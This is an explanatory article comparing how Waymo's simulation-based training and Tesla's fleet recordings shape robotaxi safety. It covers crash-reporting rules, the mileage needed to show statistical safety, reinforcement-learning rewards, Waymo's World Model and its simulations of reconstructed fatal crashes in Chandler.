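# Waymo's simulation and Tesla's fleet data: what their safety records show about two ways of teaching cars to drive safely

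## What are the two approaches, and why call them a natural experiment?

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, and Tesla, the electric-car maker, both run taxi services in American cities with cars that have no human driver, but they have trained their software differently. Waymo relies heavily on simulation. Its software drives billions of miles in a computer model of the road, where engineers can stage as many dangerous situations as they like. Tesla relies mainly on recordings from the cars it has sold, including the moments when a customer takes control back from the software. Both companies must report crashes to the same federal regulator, so comparing their safety records might suggest which kind of data produces the safer driver.

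### The two programs in December 2026

Waymo has the larger driverless service. *Waymo Expands Robotaxi Service To Denver, San Diego And Tampa* (RTTNews, 2026) reported more than 4,000 vehicles in 14 US cities in September. Most of those cars are in a few cities. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites a Bloomberg estimate of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix, compared with about 100 in Dallas and more than 50 each in Orlando and Houston. The fleet still had about 4,000 cars in late October, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026), which also cites a Semafor report that Waymo wants 8,000 by the end of 2026.

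Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, which the company calls rider-only miles, through June 2026. Waymo's safety page lists 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. These five areas make up the whole total, which does not yet include Waymo's newer cities.

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in every car to monitor the software. According to the newsletter Understanding Robots, fully driverless operation first began there in January 2026. The fleet has grown quickly since then. On 17 November the Texas register of automated vehicles listed 1,507 Teslas and 1,321 Waymos, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026), though a registered car is not necessarily carrying riders.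 About half of the Teslas were Cybercabs, two-seaters with no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla Mag's *822 Cybercab contre 734 Model Y* put the number of Teslas at 1,556 a week later and reported that the service was running around the clock in eight cities. Most of the fleet is in Texas and Florida. In California, Tesla's robotaxis still have a safety driver behind the wheel, according to a firsthand report in Understanding Robots.

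Tesla's driverless mileage is harder to determine. On 2 December the company announced that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, pointed out that Tesla had not made clear whether this includes miles with a supervisor aboard. The company's other figures suggest that it may not. Tesla's first Robotaxi Safety Report gave 3.1 million miles with no safety employee in the car between 22 January and 18 October, according to Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026). The fleet's daily average had since risen from about 81,000 miles to about 230,000, 常岩CY (2026) reported on the Chinese portal Sina in *特斯拉Robotaxi车队累计行驶里程超1609万公里*. If the daily average rose steadily over the 45 days to 2 December, the fleet would have added about 7 million miles, enough to reach 10 million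 without any supervised driving.

That is a good fit, but only between Tesla's own estimates. The public counter stood at about 6 million miles on 24 November, roughly where the old daily rate would have put it, and gained about 4 million in the next eight days. Tesla had updated the counter to account for a bigger fleet and longer hours. The live number is partly an extrapolation, so crash rates calculated from it are partly estimates too.

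Tesla's customers use a separate product, FSD (Supervised), short for Full Self-Driving, which steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver watches and remains responsible for the driving. Tesla reported 1.74 million active subscriptions in October. Lambert's (2026) *Tesla FSD ‘subscriptions’ hit 1.74M, counted the way Musk’s pay package wants* explains that this figure includes people who bought the software outright. Amar Ujala's *टेस्ला एफएसडी की बड़ी छलांग*, a report in a Hindi newspaper, cites a total of 18 billion miles from Tesla's live dashboard in late November, with 7.17 billion of them in cities. The 18 billion miles are about 66 times Waymo's driverless total. The latest billion had taken a little over three weeks, so customers were adding more than 40 million miles a day, against 230,000 for the robotaxis.

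### Who is responsible for the driving

The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into levels, two of which matter here. At Level 2, the software steers and controls the speed, but the person in the driver's seat is still the driver and must watch the road the whole time and step in when the software errs. FSD (Supervised) is a Level 2 product. Teslarati's *Tesla expands Austin Robotaxi geofence to include major suburbs* (2026) says its user "must remain attentive and is fully responsible". At Level 4, an automated driving system does all the driving within its operating domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and hours for which its developer has cleared it. If something goes wrong, the system has to bring the car to a safe stop without help from anyone inside.

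A car's automation level describes how the driving is divided between the car and a person, so the same car can change level when that division changes. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reviewed eight Cybercab crash reports, some involving Level 4 cars on driverless taxi duty and others Level 2 cars being tested with a driver at the wheel. ArenaEV's *New data reveals how often Tesla's Robotaxis hit trouble* explains that when Tesla put its Austin monitors in the passenger seat, the rides came to count as automated driving for crash reporting, although an employee was still aboard.

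The 18 billion supervised miles cannot be compared directly with the 271 million driverless ones, because a supervised crash count reflects the software and its supervisor together and does not separate their contributions. A good supervisor keeps the software's worst mistakes from becoming crashes. But if the supervisor has stopped paying attention after months of uneventful trips, the pair may do worse than either would alone.

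### Why serious crashes are so hard to count

Understanding Robots describes five robotaxi rides in San Francisco, three with Waymo and one each with Tesla and Zoox (Amazon's robotaxi company). All were close to flawless, but it concludes that this proved very little, because any serious company's cars should now get through ten or a hundred typical rides without a mistake. Deaths are rarer still. American drivers kill roughly one person every 90 million miles, so a fleet can be considerably worse than human drivers for a long time before anybody finds out.

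In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organization RAND calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than the US rate. They used the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

If p is the chance of a death in any one mile, and the miles are independent, the chance of driving n miles with no death is (1 − p)^n, which for a tiny p is almost exactly e^(−pn). Suppose the fleet is exactly as deadly as the average human driver, so that p is 1.09 in 100 million. Such a fleet could still avoid any deaths by luck, and 95% confidence requires an n large enough that this would happen only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−pn) equal to 0.05 gives n = −ln(0.05)/p, or 2.996 divided by 0.0000000109, which is about 275 million miles. A deadlier fleet would be even less likely to drive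 that far without a death, so a record this long with no deaths rules out every rate above 1.09 per 100 million miles at the same confidence. Kalra and Paddock estimated that 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

The figure of 275 million miles also assumes that the fleet has no deaths. With one death, reaching the same confidence takes about 435 million miles. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20%, rather than just putting an upper limit on it, would require data on about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would occur over 8.8 billion miles.

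Waymo's driverless total in June 2026 was just short of 275 million miles. By December, Tesla's was a few percent of that. A fleet with the same death rate as the average American driver would have about a 90% chance of driving 10 million miles without a death. Less severe crashes are more common, so they allow a comparison after fewer miles. Waymo estimates that human drivers in the areas where it operates have 0.21 crashes involving a serious injury or death per million miles. At that rate, the formula requires about 14 million miles without such a crash. Comparisons of self-driving cars with humans therefore mostly use injuries and airbag deployments, as do Waymo's claims of large crash reductions.

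### Two ways to find rare events

The same rarity makes training harder. Software that learns from examples needs examples of a child running out between parked cars or a truck shedding its load, but a test fleet of a few hundred vehicles will encounter very few of them.

Waymo creates dangerous situations in simulation. Engineers can take an ordinary moment of traffic, make another car swerve across three lanes, and run the scene thousands of times with small changes, without anyone getting hurt when the software fails. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* mentions tens of billions of miles in simulation.

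Tesla collects rare events by having so many cars on the road that some driver is always encountering something unusual. It says its US fleet has over three million vehicles, which together drive over 30 billion miles a year, and it reported in its quarterly filing for mid-2026 that it had delivered 9.7 million cars worldwide since the company began. At the average US rate of traffic deaths per mile, 30 billion miles would involve about 330 deaths and far more near misses. An event that one driver meets once in a lifetime happens somewhere in such a fleet every day. The hard part is then finding the useful seconds in all that driving and getting them back to the company.

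These answers rely on two methods of machine learning. In imitation learning, engineers show a neural network a recorded situation along with what the human driver did next, and adjust the network until its output is close to what the human did. This works well where recordings are plentiful, but small errors add up. The car drifts a little from where a human would have been, and soon it is in a position that few of the recordings cover. In reinforcement learning, the software tries actions and receives a numerical score for the results, with a heavy penalty for a collision, for example, and some credit for progress toward the destination. Training then makes the high-scoring actions more likely. The software can learn to recover from its own mistakes this way, but it has to make them first, which is only tolerable in a simulator. The simulator also has to be closed-loop, meaning that other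 road users respond to what the simulated car does. If they just repeated what they did in a recording, the score would be meaningless.

Waymo and Tesla both use simulation and real-world driving. They differ in emphasis, and the difference was sharper some years ago than it is now. Waymo's simulations start from what its cars have recorded on real roads, and the company insists in the same article that nothing replaces driverless experience.

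### What a natural experiment needs

A researcher with unlimited money could settle which approach is safer by building identical cars, training half of them on simulated driving and half on recorded driving, sending them all out on the same streets, and counting the crashes. Waymo and Tesla have never run such a test together. The next best thing is a natural experiment, in which events outside the researcher's control have sorted people or things into groups much as an experimenter would have done.

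The classic example of a natural experiment comes from London in 1854. Two water companies supplied the same districts south of the Thames, often on the same streets. Lambeth had recently moved its intake upriver, above the city's sewage, while Southwark and Vauxhall still drew from the dirty stretch. The physician John Snow went door to door to find out which company served each house where someone had died of cholera. In the first seven weeks of that summer's epidemic, he counted 315 deaths per 10,000 houses for Southwark and Vauxhall and 37 for Lambeth.

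Snow's comparison is convincing because three conditions held. First, each house got its water from one company or the other, so the cause differed cleanly between the groups. Second, the groups were comparable, because both companies supplied rich and poor, in large houses and small, and many tenants did not know which company they had. Third, the outcome measured in both groups was death from cholera, taken from the same death records.

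For Waymo and Tesla to meet these conditions, their cars would have to differ mainly in the source of their training data and drive in similar traffic, and both records would have to define a crash the same way. The companies chose their approaches for commercial reasons, not to set up a comparison, and "natural experiment" is an analyst's description of the result. The cars also differ in their sensors, their maps and the places they serve, so they are less alike than Snow's households were. How much this weakens the comparison depends on what the two records contain.

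### The Standing General Order

Most of what outsiders know about these crashes comes from a Standing General Order that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, issued in 2021. It requires companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system or a Level 2 driver-assistance system was running at impact or within the 30 seconds before. NHTSA publishes the reports in separate files for the two kinds of system. Crashes of Waymo's driverless cars and Tesla's driverless robotaxis go into the automated-driving file, while crashes of Tesla customers using FSD (Supervised) go into the driver-assistance file.

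Comparing raw crash counts from the two files is close to worthless. The files have very different reporting thresholds. Operators of automated driving systems must report every crash with an alleged injury or an airbag deployment, and many with minor damage at most, regardless of fault. Waymo estimates that 41% of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, changed both vehicles' speeds by less than 1 mph. For Level 2 systems, the order covers only more serious cases, such as a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment or a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist. If a customer scrapes a bollard while using FSD (Supervised), the crash doesn't appear in the file. Manufacturers also can't report crashes they don't learn about. Waymo owns its cars and has their sensor recordings, while Tesla depends on data that a customer's car transmits or on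 somebody getting in touch.

Even within one file, the automated-driving reports from Tesla's robotaxis cover both rides with an employee monitoring from the passenger seat and rides with no monitor. The rules have also changed. According to release notes from Waymo (2025), a third amendment to the order took effect after 16 June 2025, and the data now come in separate files for the old and new rules.

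The order does not require companies to report how far their cars have driven. It provides crash counts, but calculating a crash rate also requires mileage, which companies can choose whether to publish. Waymo releases driverless miles for each area alongside its crash data. For its robotaxis, Tesla publishes a Robotaxi Safety Report and a running mileage counter. For FSD (Supervised), it publishes the dashboard total, which combines miles from years of software versions. Tesla compiles that total from trip data that each car sends after the driver shifts into park.

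## How does Waymo use simulation to train and test its driving software?

A typical Waymo simulation begins with a recording from one of the company's cars, whose sensors log the road, the signals and the movements of everyone nearby as it drives through traffic. Engineers can then run newer software in the same scene to see what it would do. But the recording shows only what happened around that car, and the newer software will soon take a different path.

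### Why replaying a recording is not enough

Suppose a Waymo car on a freeway braked when another driver cut in front of it, and in a simulation of the same drive, new software brakes slightly earlier. After three seconds, the simulated car is six meters behind where the real one was, and the cameras took no pictures from that position at that moment. The vehicle behind also moves exactly as it did in the original drive, so it may hit the simulated car, even though a real driver would have slowed down.

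Replayed road users hit the simulated car often enough to distort results. In the Waymo research paper *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) trained driving software in a simulator where the other road users replayed their recorded movements. They sorted 40 failures of their best software by cause. In 15 of them, a replayed road user had hit the simulated car after the car departed from the recording.

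Waymo calls this kind of replay open-loop simulation. Researchers also use the term for a more limited test, in which the software proposes a path that the simulated car never follows, and a program measures how far that path lies from the one the human took. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, notes that this test scores the software only in situations that a human driver reached, and often penalizes good alternatives to what the human did. The test can also miss mistakes that take time to matter. According to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), a deviation that is harmless over four seconds can grow over several minutes, for instance when the car misses a green light.

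Closed-loop simulation avoids these problems by recalculating the scene after every action. According to Waymo (2020), once the car leaves the recorded path, the other road users have to respond to its new position, and the simulator may have to generate what the sensors would pick up from there.

Simulated road users can be simple. In Waymax, a simulator that Waymo released for researchers, a vehicle can follow its recorded path while a formula adjusts its speed to the traffic around it. A neural network can produce more varied behavior. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a Waymo network that could control simulated road users. It takes in the road layout, the traffic lights and five seconds of everyone's movements, then predicts the next small movement of eight road users at once. It adds those movements to the history and predicts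 again. Each prediction accounts for what the other road users have just done, so a simulated driver can slow for a car that was somewhere else in the recording.

In their closed-loop tests, Baniodeh and colleagues combined simulated road users that had learned from human driving with others that only replayed their recorded movements. They also found that testing against recorded driving can be useful. As they trained larger versions of one network on more data, both its errors against recorded driving and its closed-loop failures fell. Studies comparing networks of different designs have often found no such agreement between the two measures.

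### One dangerous lane change, step by step

Waymo gives a car swerving across three lanes of a freeway as an example of an event worth simulating. The company has not published the full history of such a case, but its posts and research papers describe the individual steps.

First, software converts the sensor log into a compact description of the lanes and of each road user's position, speed, heading and size, updated ten or more times a second. Engineers can then alter speeds and positions and add other road users, a practice called fuzzing. Waymo (2017) explained how it did this for a left turn at a flashing yellow arrow in the Phoenix suburbs. For the lane change, combining ten speeds, ten starting gaps and ten moments for the swerve would make a thousand versions of one event.

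Next, the simulator supplies the software's input. In the two research papers above, the driving software received the positions of other road users directly, which is enough to test its decisions. Testing whether the car would notice the swerving vehicle in heavy rain also requires simulated camera images and simulated data from lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Waymo (2021) gave the example of a spring shower in Detroit at sunset, with simulated raindrops on the sensors.

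The software then responds, a fraction of a second at a time. In Baniodeh and colleagues' tests, it generated 128 possible paths, picked one that lay close to the others and made reasonable progress along the route, and followed it for only a tenth of a second. The simulator then advanced the whole scene, and the software planned again. A 30-second scene therefore contained 300 decisions, each of which could change the traffic the software faced next.

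A scoring program turns the result into numbers. Lu and colleagues used two penalties. The one for collisions was

reward = min(d − 1, 0)

where d is the distance in meters to the nearest vehicle. Keeping at least a meter away costs nothing, passing at 40 centimeters costs 0.6, and contact costs 1. The penalty for leaving the road starts a meter inside the edge and reaches its maximum of 2 a meter beyond it.

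Engineers then retrain the software on these scores. Since a bad decision may cause a crash only seconds later, the software has to learn the long-run value of an action as well as its immediate reward. Reinforcement learning expresses this in the state-action value function:

Q(s, a) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

Here s is the situation, a is the action, R₀, R₁ and so on are the rewards at each successive step, and E is the average over possible outcomes. The discount γ is a number below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Lu and colleagues set it to 0.92, so a collision ten steps ahead counted for about 43% of an immediate one. In the lane change, easing off at the first sign of the swerve should come to have a higher value than holding speed, even though neither has brought a penalty yet. Michigan Engineering (2025), in an interview with Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov, noted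 that this function was already in his doctoral thesis.

Software trained only on safety penalties drives poorly, because it can avoid most collisions by barely moving. When Lu and colleagues trained software this way, it swerved, accelerated abruptly and covered 71% of the distance that the human drivers did. When they also trained it to imitate human driving, it covered 88%. On the hardest 1% of scenes, the software trained with both methods crashed or left the road in 2.6% of ten-second segments, compared with 4.2% for the best software trained only to imitate. Across all driving, the two were about equally safe. The penalties helped most in dangerous scenes, where there were few human examples to copy.

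Finally, engineers run the new software through the original event and its variations, and then through other scenes that the change might have affected. After teaching its cars to inch forward at that flashing yellow arrow, Waymo could test the skill at every intersection with such an arrow that its cars had come across, including more than 60 in the suburb of Chandler. A fair test also needs scenes the software has not trained on, since otherwise it might pass by having learned the particular scene. For this reason, Lu and colleagues kept all of a car's recordings from a given day in the same set, either training or test.

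### Driver, Simulator and Critic

In December 2025, Waymo disclosed how it organizes the training and testing of its driving software. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) reported that the disclosure came after several Waymo cars had killed pets, though a spokesperson denied that it was a response to bad press. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes three parts. The Driver plans the car's movements. The Simulator creates the scenes used to train and test the Driver. The Critic finds and grades bad driving in simulation and in logs from the road.

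All three come from one large network, the Waymo Foundation Model. Engineers first adapt it into a large "teacher" version for each job. These teachers are too big to run in a car, or to simulate hundreds of millions of miles at a reasonable cost, so the engineers train smaller "student" networks to imitate them. The student Driver runs in the car, where a separate layer of software checks its planned paths.

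Waymo describes two learning loops. The inner loop is reinforcement learning in the Simulator, as in the lane-change example, so it doesn't require driving real cars.

The outer loop starts with the Critic searching the logs of real driverless trips for anything the car should have done better. Waymo then generates improved versions of the car's behavior in those moments and adds them to the training data. The Simulator tests the retrained Driver, and the Critic checks whether the fault is gone. Waymo releases the new version only after a separate safety review. A fault found in one city can therefore lead to changes in how cars drive in another.

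Because the Driver, Simulator and Critic share an underlying network, they may also share its errors. If the network misjudges some kind of road user, the Driver may handle it badly, the Simulator may portray it wrongly and the Critic may miss both mistakes. Waymo acknowledges part of this risk, warning that without a good Critic the Driver might end up "grading its own homework". Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, raised a similar concern in Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026): "You have AI talking to AI. Where's the ground truth?" Waymo's safeguards include feedback from riders and engineers who examine the difficult cases, but outsiders can't tell how many shared errors these catch.

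### The Waymo World Model

In February 2026, Waymo announced its World Model, a new way of generating simulated scenes. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system that creates interactive video from a text description. A world model predicts what will appear next based on what has appeared so far and the actions of the viewer, or in this case the car. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) reported in *Genie 3* that the original Genie 3 could produce 24 frames a second and keep a scene consistent for a few minutes.

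DeepMind had trained Genie 3 on a large and varied collection of videos, so it could depict many things that Waymo's cars had never encountered. Waymo then trained it further on driving and taught it to produce lidar data alongside camera images. The company's demonstrations include simulations of a tornado, an elephant in the road and a truck facing the wrong way.

Engineers can control the World Model in three ways. They can specify the car's driving actions, for example to test whether it could have safely gone ahead where it actually yielded. They can change the scene layout by moving road users, signals or the road itself. They can also use ordinary language to request a different time of day, different weather or an entirely new scene. The World Model can also convert dashcam or phone video into a simulation with Waymo's full set of camera and lidar data. Waymo's examples come from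 Norway and from Arches and Death Valley national parks in the US.

The older way to make a realistic scene is to reconstruct it from recorded images. In one common method, 3D Gaussian splatting, a program fits many soft, colored blobs to the recording until they match the camera's images when viewed from the same positions. The result can look excellent along the original route. But if the simulated car changes lanes, its cameras may face the side of a van that was never photographed, and the image becomes distorted. *Point as Skeleton* (2026) also describes reconstructions as most reliable near the recorded path.

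A generative model can fill in the missing side of the van because its training data included many vans. This is why Waymo's simulations stay coherent on completely new routes. But the missing parts are guesses. The real van might have had its door open, with someone about to step out, and the recording would not show it.

Genie 3 also had weaknesses that matter for simulating traffic. Parker-Holder and Fruchter listed complex interactions between several independent agents as an unsolved problem, and the system could not reproduce real places with perfect accuracy. Small errors also tend to build up because each new frame depends on earlier frames the model generated. *HelloWorld* (2026), which connects a different world model to driving software, notes that both move further from the recorded drive as a simulation goes on. Waymo has since produced a more efficient version for longer scenes,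 but has not published how much these problems still affect it.

Waymo has offered demonstrations of the World Model but no figures for its general accuracy. It told Axios that internal benchmarks showed its "highest level of realism to date". Waabi, a competitor, reported 99.7% on its own measure of how closely its software's driving in simulation matches its driving on real roads. Outsiders don't know how often the Waymo Driver makes the same decision in a generated scene as in the real one, or how quickly the match worsens away from the recorded route. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) shows one useful way to compare simulators. It kept the driving software, traffic and starting positions the same and swapped only a reconstruction-based sensor simulator for a generative one, so any difference in the driving came from the simulated sensor data.

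Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University and former adviser to NHTSA, told Axios that developers were not testing world models enough. She was especially critical of using simulated data both to build a world model and to validate it.

Even an accurate simulator helps only if engineers use it for the right scenes and the software learns from them. The World Model demonstrations included a flooded suburban street. Vincent (2026), in a column for the Chinese site DoNews, reports that Waymo recalled about 3,800 robotaxis in May because some might fail to avoid standing water, and 3,871 in June because some might drive into closed construction zones on freeways. Investigators were already looking into Waymo cars that had failed to stop for school buses in Austin. A spokesperson declined to comment when Transport Topics asked whether the company had simulated such encounters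 (*Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Boost Robotaxi Rollout*, 2026). Without an answer, nobody outside Waymo can tell whether its simulations lacked these scenes, showed them unrealistically, or showed them realistically but still didn't teach the software enough.

### How much real driving the method needs

Waymo trains its simulated traffic on recordings of how people behave. Baniodeh and colleagues used a dataset from 5.6 million miles and 447,000 hours of driving, all with a Waymo safety driver controlling the car by hand. They calculated that, for the best results with their kind of network, the number of training examples had to rise roughly as the 0.44 power of the computation, so ten times the computation called for about 2.8 times as many examples of recorded driving.

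Choosing the right recordings can matter more than having a lot of them. Lu and colleagues used a program to predict which recorded scenes would lead to a collision or near miss if Waymo's planning software drove them again. Software trained to imitate the driving in 6.4 million unselected segments failed in 9.7% of the hardest test scenes. Software trained on 400,000 segments from the most difficult tenth of another dataset failed in 5.8%. Training on only the hardest 1%, about 40,000 segments, raised the failure rate to 7.7%, because the software also needed plenty of ordinary driving.

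Waymo relied heavily on data from human-driven miles in its early years, but they are no longer its main source. The company reported in December 2025 that its driverless mileage far exceeded its human-driven mileage. In the outer loop, the Critic searches the driverless miles for mistakes. These miles also show how people behave around a car with nobody at the wheel, which recordings of human drivers can't show.

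Engineers have to calibrate the simulator by comparing simulated behavior with measurements from real driving and correcting the differences. If real drivers in some city leave two-second gaps and simulated ones leave three, the software will learn to merge into spaces that aren't there. Waymo (2020) used millions of real miles for calibration. Calibration has to continue because streets change. Waymo (2021) pointed to the rise of scooters and similar small vehicles, and to the outdoor seating that had spread into San Francisco's parking spaces in 2020.

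Waymo claimed in an August 2026 post by Srikanth Thirumalai that nothing replaces driverless experience. Thirumalai argued that simulations and human supervisors can hide some problems, which appear only when the software has sole responsibility for the car. Waymo has an obvious interest in this claim, since it has far more driverless miles than Tesla, and Thirumalai used the same passage to criticize companies that hope to turn driver assistance into full autonomy. But Waymo has also invested heavily in simulation and could easily have claimed more for it. If Thirumalai is right, Waymo's safety record comes partly from driverless experience, so it can't be credited to simulation alone when compared with Tesla's.

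### What a simulated mile measures

The same August post lists tens of billions of simulated miles next to the millions of miles that Waymo's cars drive each week, but it is unclear whether the simulated figure is also weekly. If it is, Waymo would be simulating more than a trillion miles a year. A running total would fit the company's earlier figures better. Waymo (2017) reported 2.5 billion simulated miles over the previous year, and the total had passed 10 billion by July 2019, according to Leftlane News' *Waymo reaches 10 million real-world miles, 10 billion in simulation* (2019).

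Either way, the number of simulated miles is a rough guide to how much testing and practice the company can run, but it doesn't measure how many different situations the software has met. Waymo's 2017 count included repeated practice on hard cases and new runs through every mile its real cars had ever driven. At 65 mph, the 30-second lane change covers a little over half a mile. A thousand versions of it add up to about 540 miles, and testing 100 successive releases of the software on all of them brings the total to about 54,000 miles, all based on one driver's swerve.

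The count also doesn't measure realism. Popular Science quoted an engineer at Drive.ai, another self-driving company, who compared building some simulated scenarios by hand to making a video game. A mile in such a scene counts the same as one with detailed camera and lidar data. In November 2026 Baidu, which runs China's largest robotaxi service, announced a world model that generates camera and lidar data for up to 100,000 kilometers (about 62,000 miles) of driving a day, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*. Waymo's 2017 figure works out to 6.8 million miles a day, roughly 110 times as much. Most of Waymo's miles were probably much simpler to compute, since its simulator is unlikely to have been a hundred times better in 2017.

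Dolgov said in 2019 that a good simulator needs fidelity as well as scale. He used "fidelity" to mean how well the simulated world behaves and how closely it represents what a car will meet on the road, rather than how good it looks.

Simulated miles cannot count toward the 275 million miles a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it is no deadlier than human drivers. That figure applies only to independent miles in ordinary traffic, where deaths occur at their real rate. Engineers choose simulated miles because they are dangerous, run them repeatedly, and rely on the simulator to predict who would have been hurt.

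## How well do Waymo's simulations match real crashes and real roads?

Waymo tested its software in simulations of fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, and the software avoided more than nine in ten of the collisions. This result assumes that the simulator is accurate. Waymo has published much less about checking the simulator's predictions against what the same software does on a real road or a test track.

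### Seventy-two fatal crashes

*Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) began with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler from 2008 to 2017. The researchers obtained records for 92 and dropped one because the road had changed too much. For each remaining crash, they checked whether Waymo's software could replace either of the first two road users to collide. It could not replace pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists, heavy vehicles or cars towing trailers. They also left out roads with speed limits above 45 mph, where Waymo did not yet run driverless cars, and vehicles headed somewhere off Waymo's map, such as a private driveway. This left 72 crashes and 91 vehicles to replace.

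Each of those vehicles was either an initiator or a responder. The initiator was the first to do something unexpected, such as running a red light, and the responder had to deal with it. These roles do not imply legal blame. There were 52 initiators and 39 responders, so in 19 of the crashes the software was tested in both roles, in separate simulations.

An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes from police reports, photographs, scene diagrams, witness statements and, in some cases, the cars' data recorders. It estimated everyone's speed and path, and the timing of the traffic lights. The engineers did not know that Waymo was the client or that anyone planned to simulate a self-driving car, so they had no reason to favor its software.

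As the initiator, Waymo's software avoided all 52 collisions without braking or swerving hard. As the responder, it avoided 32 of 39 (82%) and made four (10%) less severe. The other three (8%) were unchanged. In all three, another vehicle rear-ended the car, which in one case was waiting at a red light.

The perfect score for initiators is less impressive than it looks because most of the human initiators had run a red light, turned across traffic or drifted out of their lane. Software that obeys signals and stays in its lane won't repeat those mistakes, provided it detects the signal and the lane. The test could not reveal mistakes that only software would make.

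The responder results are more informative, since a careful driver can still meet a reckless one. The software avoided all ten collisions with pedestrians, all three with cyclists, both head-on crashes and 17 of the 21 crashes at intersections. In 20 of the 32 collisions it avoided, it slowed or moved early enough to need no emergency maneuver, which Scanlon and colleagues defined as braking harder than 0.5 g or turning faster than 8.3 degrees a second. With only 39 crashes, the true share the software would avoid could be anywhere from about 67% to 91%, even if these crashes were a random sample of a larger population.

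### One crash, step by step

In one of the four crashes that the software made less severe, a car going straight through an intersection hit an oncoming car that had turned left in front of it. The first car was going 51 mph at impact, according to the reconstruction. The study included only roads with speed limits of 45 mph or less, so the driver of that car was speeding.

Waymo's software keeps to the speed limit, so if it had simply replaced the speeding driver, it would have arrived later, perhaps after the other car had cleared the intersection. To keep this from spoiling the test, Scanlon and colleagues first worked out where the two cars would have met if neither driver had reacted. They then ran the software along the same route without the turning car, and timed its start so that it would reach that spot when the speeding driver would have. Finally, they put the turning car back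 and ran the scene again, starting with the Waymo car too far away for its sensors to detect the turning car.

The simulated Waymo car slowed but still hit the turning car, at 29 mph. A physical model calculated how sharply the impact would change each vehicle's speed and from which direction the force would come. A statistical model based on past crashes then used these results to estimate a 12% risk of serious injury, down from 29% in the original crash. Part of the improvement came from obeying the speed limit, because the Waymo car was going at least 6 mph slower than the original driver before it braked.

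Somebody died in the original crash, yet the modelled risk of serious injury was only 29%. Deaths often depend on things the model leaves out, such as a passenger's health. The four risk reductions are best read as comparisons between impacts. They varied widely, and in the least successful case, which involved a motorcyclist, the risk fell only from 48% to 37%.

### What the simulations assumed

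Several assumptions made the test harder for Waymo. The other driver in the simulation never braked or swerved, even if the real one had. When a traffic light had turned green as a car approached, the simulator often kept it green throughout, so the Waymo car arrived at full speed. Scanlon and colleagues also ran every case five times and counted the worst result, though no case ended in a collision in some runs and a miss in others.

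Other assumptions made crashes easier for the simulated Waymo car to avoid. The reconstructions mostly left out traffic that was not part of the crash, so there was usually no van blocking its view of the turning car and no one in the next lane if it swerved. The simulator modeled perception, including the sensors' range, field of view and delays, but only at average performance. Real sensors sometimes perform worse than average, and a crash is more likely when they do.

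The study also used a single version of each crash, although police records leave speeds and positions uncertain. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that the software avoided some intersection crashes by small margins, so a slightly faster car might have produced a collision. They all worked for Waymo, as did everyone who wrote the other Waymo studies below. The outside firm did not check the simulator or the results.

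### An attentive human in the same crashes

Drivers in fatal crashes are often drunk, tired or distracted, so doing better than they did is a low standard. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, uses a higher one. It compares Waymo's software with a model of a sober driver who is always watching the danger, which no real driver does consistently. The model is called NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict".

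NIEON's response time depends on how quickly a situation becomes alarming. Suppose an oncoming car begins to turn left. At first a driver may expect it to stop and yield, and it takes some further movement to make clear that it won't. The model calls the time between the first surprising sign and the point where the danger is clear the ramp-up time, and calculates

response time = a + b × ramp-up time

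where a and b come from recordings of real drivers who had their eyes on the road. The model then brakes, reaching a maximum deceleration of 8.3 meters per second squared in under 0.3 seconds. It can also swerve left or right while braking.

The comparison begins when an emergency arises. Until then, Waymo's software drives both cars, so NIEON starts with the same speed and position. Of the 39 responder cases, 16 remained after excluding the three rear-end collisions and the 20 cases in which Waymo's software avoided a collision without an emergency maneuver.

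Scanlon and colleagues added up the risk of serious injury across those 16 cases and calculated

risk removed = 1 − (total simulated risk ÷ total original risk)

Waymo's software avoided 12 collisions and removed 93% of the risk, while NIEON, a model of an attentive human driver, avoided 10 and removed 84%. These percentages count an avoided collision as having zero risk.

The difference came mainly from responding sooner. In three of the six crashes NIEON failed to avoid, it had not started to brake or swerve before impact. At NIEON's full braking, starting half a second earlier reduces the impact speed by at least 9 mph.

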